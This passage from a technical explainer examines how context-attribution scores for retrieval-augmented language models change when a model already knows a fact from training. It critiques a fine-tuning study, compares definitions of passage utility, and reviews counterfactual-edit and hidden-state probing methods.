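A sentence that supports an answer can score close to zero if the model already learned the fact in training, as in the earlier example of Germany's capital. The table compares that case with one in which the model couldn't have learned the fact. Each prompt contains one retrieved sentence, which states the answer, and the probabilities are invented.

| | Capital of Germany: "Berlin" | River at Orvik: "the Lenna" |
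|---|---|---|
| Probability without the sentence | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Probability with the sentence | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Score in log-probability | 0.04 | 6.80 |
| Score in logits | 1.65 | 9.10 |

With only one source, the leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley scores are the same, so a different credit rule would not raise the score of the sentence about Berlin. The scale matters more, because the sentence about Orvik scores 165 times as high as the one about Berlin in log-probability but only 5.5 times as high in logits.

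What the model learned in training acts like an extra copy of the sentence that no ablation can delete. If the model knows only some of the facts it needs, the credit moves to the sentences that supply the rest. For the Mira Dahl question, with correctness as v, the Shapley values would be:

| What the model already knows | A (birthplace) | B (river) | C (river) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
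| Her birthplace | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The river at Orvik | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt and the answer are the same in every row.

### Planting knowledge by fine-tuning

Trinh and colleagues tested how scores change when a model learns the subject of the retrieved text. The training data of most public models is unknown, so they planted the knowledge themselves by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Their 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity come from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which measures hazardous knowledge and supports research on making models unlearn it. Two collections of text accompany the questions, a "retain" corpus and a "forget" corpus. The experiment had five steps:

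1. Fine-tune each model on the retain corpus and never on the forget corpus.
2. For each question, search both corpora using the question and its correct answer, and take ten passages of up to 500 tokens from each.
3. Have GPT-4o rate the passages from 0 to 10, and keep the best three from each corpus.
4. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o rewrite them as one continuous document, with a marker at the start of each passage's content.
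5. Score the six passages with *ContextCite*, *TokenShapley*, AttriBoT and TracLLM, on both the original and the fine-tuned model.

The models were LLaMA 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy when answering without any passages from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent for LLaMA 3 8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

The first new measure, cross-model consistency, compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, which in its standard form is

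RBO = (1 − ρ) × Σ ρᵈ⁻¹ × A_d, summed over depths d = 1, 2, 3, …

A_d is the share of the first d passages that the two rankings have in common. Trinh and colleagues set ρ to 0.5, so half the weight depends on whether the same passage is first in both rankings. An overall score of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Method | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextCite* | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
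| *TokenShapley* | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random rankings of six passages would have an average overlap of about 0.32, so the lowest values are close to chance. If everything below first place were random, an overlap of 0.34 would mean that the top passage stayed the same for about a fifth of the questions, and an overlap of 0.56 would mean that it stayed the same for just over half.

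The second measure, source-separation precision, tests whether the scores show which passages came from the training corpus. It is the share of passages that a method assigns to the right source ("memory" for the retain corpus, "context" for the forget corpus). It covers only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without passages but the original model does not. Guessing gives 0.5, and all the results were close to that. The best was 0.52, for *TokenShapley* on LLaMA 3 8B.

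After fine-tuning, the scores also shifted downwards for *ContextCite*, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the answer's log-probability. *TokenShapley*'s scores, which depend on similarities between hidden states (the model's internal representations of each token), changed only slightly. One would expect this pattern if knowing the answer lowers the measured effect of removing text.

### Problems with the design

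The source-separation test requires information that removal scores can't provide. It uses only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer unaided, and the passages from both corpora are included because they are relevant to the question. Removing a passage from the forget corpus may therefore change the answer no more than removing one from the retain corpus. Even a perfect measure of removal effects could score all six passages near zero, which would make its source labels no better than guesses.

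None of the four methods was designed to label sources, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that turn scores into labels. For AttriBoT and *TokenShapley*, a passage counts as "context" if it has at least a sixth of the total positive score. For *ContextCite* and TracLLM, the rule divides each positive score by the highest one to get c, and labels the passage "context" if

c ≥ p₀ × (1 − c),

where p₀, between 0 and 1, measures how well the model recovers the answer without passages. If p₀ is 1, a passage needs at least half the highest score. Both rules discard the absolute size of the scores, so the top passage gets the label "context" even if removing it has almost no effect. Better thresholds would not have helped, though. On the two smaller models, the scores failed to separate the sources at any threshold.

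Fine-tuning controls what the model learns, but it is an imperfect substitute for pretraining, where the same fact may appear in many different texts. It is also unclear what these models learned. In unlearning research, the forget corpus represents what a model should lose and the retain corpus what it should keep, so it is surprising that the retain corpus would answer questions about hazardous knowledge. Yet Qwen3-8B reached 96.8 per cent. At one point the paper describes the questions and answers themselves as drawn from the training set. If the models were trained on them, they may have memorised the answers without learning what the three passages say, and the label "memory" would be wrong for those passages.

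The consistency result also lacks a control. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, or repeating *ContextCite* with a new random seed, would show how much the rankings change when the model learns nothing relevant. *TokenShapley*'s results suggest they would change a good deal, because its scores barely moved but its rankings still changed about as much as *ContextCite*'s on the two smaller models. If each model's scores refer to its own answer, some change is also inevitable wherever fine-tuning corrected a wrong answer.

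Rewriting the passages adds another uncertainty. GPT-4o was told to keep every fact and add only transitions, but a passage in a continuous document may depend on the one before it, so deleting one can damage the next. The rewritten text also no longer matches the wording the model saw in training. GPT-4o was told to rate retain passages for relevance to the question but forget passages for how well they supported the correct answer, another difference that should have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

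### Is a low score a mistake?

Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage which supports the answer deserves the same credit whether or not the model could have answered without it. In their example, a retrieved sentence correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. If the model could have answered without this sentence, the sentence scores low, and a system that discards low-scoring text would delete the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer.

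Cohen-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that when a model states something it learned in training, a contributive method should not attribute the statement to any part of the context. They concede that users may find a low score for a supporting sentence unintuitive, but they don't count it as an error.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, build the second view into a definition. They define the utility of a passage d for a model L and a question q as

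u(d; L, q) = accuracy of L with d − accuracy of L with no passage.

A passage is useful under this definition only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, only about half of the passages that people had marked as evidence were useful to a given model. Some were not useful because the model already knew the answer, and others because the model failed to use the answer they contained. Zhang and colleagues accept that a passage can still have value when the model already knows the answer, because a reader can use it to check the claim.

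The two views answer different questions, and there is a third question that neither answers:

| Question | How to test it | Result for a known fact that the prompt also states |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence support the answer? | Read the sentence | Yes |
| Would the answer change without it? | Delete the sentence | No, or barely |
| Did the model take the answer from it? | Change the fact in the sentence | Either is possible |

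Low consistency is a fault only in a score meant to measure how much a sentence supports the answer. A score that measures the effect of deleting the sentence should change when the model learns the fact.

A low deletion score also doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence. *Cited but Unused* took 220 claims containing a number or date that Qwen2.5-7B could also give without any passages, and replaced that value in the passages with a false one. The model repeated the false value in 191 cases, so it evidently tends to follow the passages even when it could answer from memory. Deleting the passages might have left many of the original answers unchanged, even though the model had usually used them.

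The choice between the views affects how much publishers are paid. If a search company pays according to deletion effects, an article earns less once the model has learned its contents, so the company could reduce its payments by training on the articles it retrieves. Paying for support would remove that incentive, but would also pay for articles that made no difference to the answer.

### Reporting the score without retrieval

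The simplest remedy is to report the answer's probability without retrieval next to the scores. Computing Shapley values already requires v for the empty prompt, so this usually takes no extra run. In the Berlin example, a user would see that the answer had a probability of 0.95 without retrieval and that the sentences together added only 0.04 to its log-probability. This is particularly important when software displays scores as percentages. If two sentences contribute 0.03 and 0.01, showing them as 75 and 25 per cent makes a negligible effect look large.

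The answer's probability without retrieval also helps explain why every leave-one-out score for an answer is low. If that probability is high, the model probably learned the answer in training. If it is low, but the probability with the full prompt is high, the retrieved text supplied the answer, and several sentences probably state the same fact.

However, the result depends on the instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7 per cent of questions correctly with no passages. When it was given three irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it declined all 147 questions it was asked. Under such an instruction, deleting the supporting sentence may make an answer unlikely even if the model knows it well, and the sentence will then score high. Removing the instruction from the empty prompt shows what the model knows, but the runs with and without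 passages then differ in more than the retrieved text. Running the empty prompt both with and without the instruction would separate what the model knows from the effect of the instruction.

Whether a model seems to know an answer also depends on whether one asks for the answer or measures its probability. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models often failed to produce facts such as a book's author, yet gave the right name a higher probability than a random alternative. The evidence is weak for the hardest categories, because the lowest reported accuracy, 50 per cent, is what guessing between two names would give.

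A high probability without retrieval suggests that the answer may come from memory but does not prove it. In *Cited but Unused*, the model answered from memory, keeping its original value despite the edit, in 13.2 per cent of the claims it could make unaided and 2.9 per cent of the others.

### Invented, edited and recent facts

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing an attribution method on invented facts, like those about Mira Dahl. A correct answer must then come from the prompt, so some sentence should score high. Such a test shows whether the method works when the prompt is the only source, but not where a model got its answer to a real question.

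Changing a real fact in the passages can test whether a particular answer came from memory, but the result depends on how the fact is changed. *Cited but Unused* at first changed values in the passages but not in their titles, so "2016" still appeared in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the measured rate of answers from memory. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 per cent when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B output both values with a comment that the source seemed wrong.

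Events after a model's training ended are another source of unfamiliar facts. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia text from before March 2017 with text from after February 2018, and treated only the older text as part of the models' training data. Their classifiers used the change in hidden states when the text was added to the prompt, and distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95. But they tested models such as Llama 3.1, which were released years after 2018 and had probably trained on much of the newer text too. The classifiers may have detected the age of the text rather than whether the model remembered it. Yu and colleagues also caution that their method doesn't identify the source of any single answer.

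### Predicting the source from hidden states

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. They built the training data from Wikipedia passages so that only one source was available in each example:

1. Choose a name in a passage and test with three prompts whether the model can supply it without the passage.
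2. If it can, remove the name from the passage, so that the model has to answer from memory.
3. If it can't, leave the name in, so that the model has to read it.
4. Record the model's hidden states as it completes a sentence that calls for the name.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models. The main classifier is a logistic regression on a weighted average of the model's layers. Its F1 score was between 0.91 and 0.92 at the first token of the answer, and a more complex classifier reached 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the passage's text reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording reveals some of what they predict, but not most of it.

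On two other question sets, the main classifier was right in 92 to over 99 per cent of cases. One set always included a passage and the other never did, so a classifier could have succeeded just by detecting a passage. To rule this out, Brink and colleagues paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the classifier still attributed 92 per cent of the answers to memory. When an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, its score fell to 0.724, and the more complex classifier's score fell to 0.541, close to chance.

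The hardest case, and the most important here, is when the model knows the fact and the prompt also states it. The classifier attributed 87.1 per cent of such answers to the prompt, close to the 86.8 per cent of claims (191 of 220) that followed the edited passages in *Cited but Unused*. The agreement is encouraging, but the experiments used different questions, and the classifier had no training examples in which both sources were available. No one has correct labels for these answers to check its attributions against. A classifier can also pick up information in the hidden states that does not affect the model's choice, a problem that *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) identifies in earlier work.

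Such a classifier requires access to the model's hidden states and separate training for each model. It also gives only one label per answer, so it can't replace scores for individual sentences. If a model had learned in training that the Lenna runs through Orvik but got Mira Dahl's birthplace from the prompt, its answer would depend on both sources, and neither label would be right.
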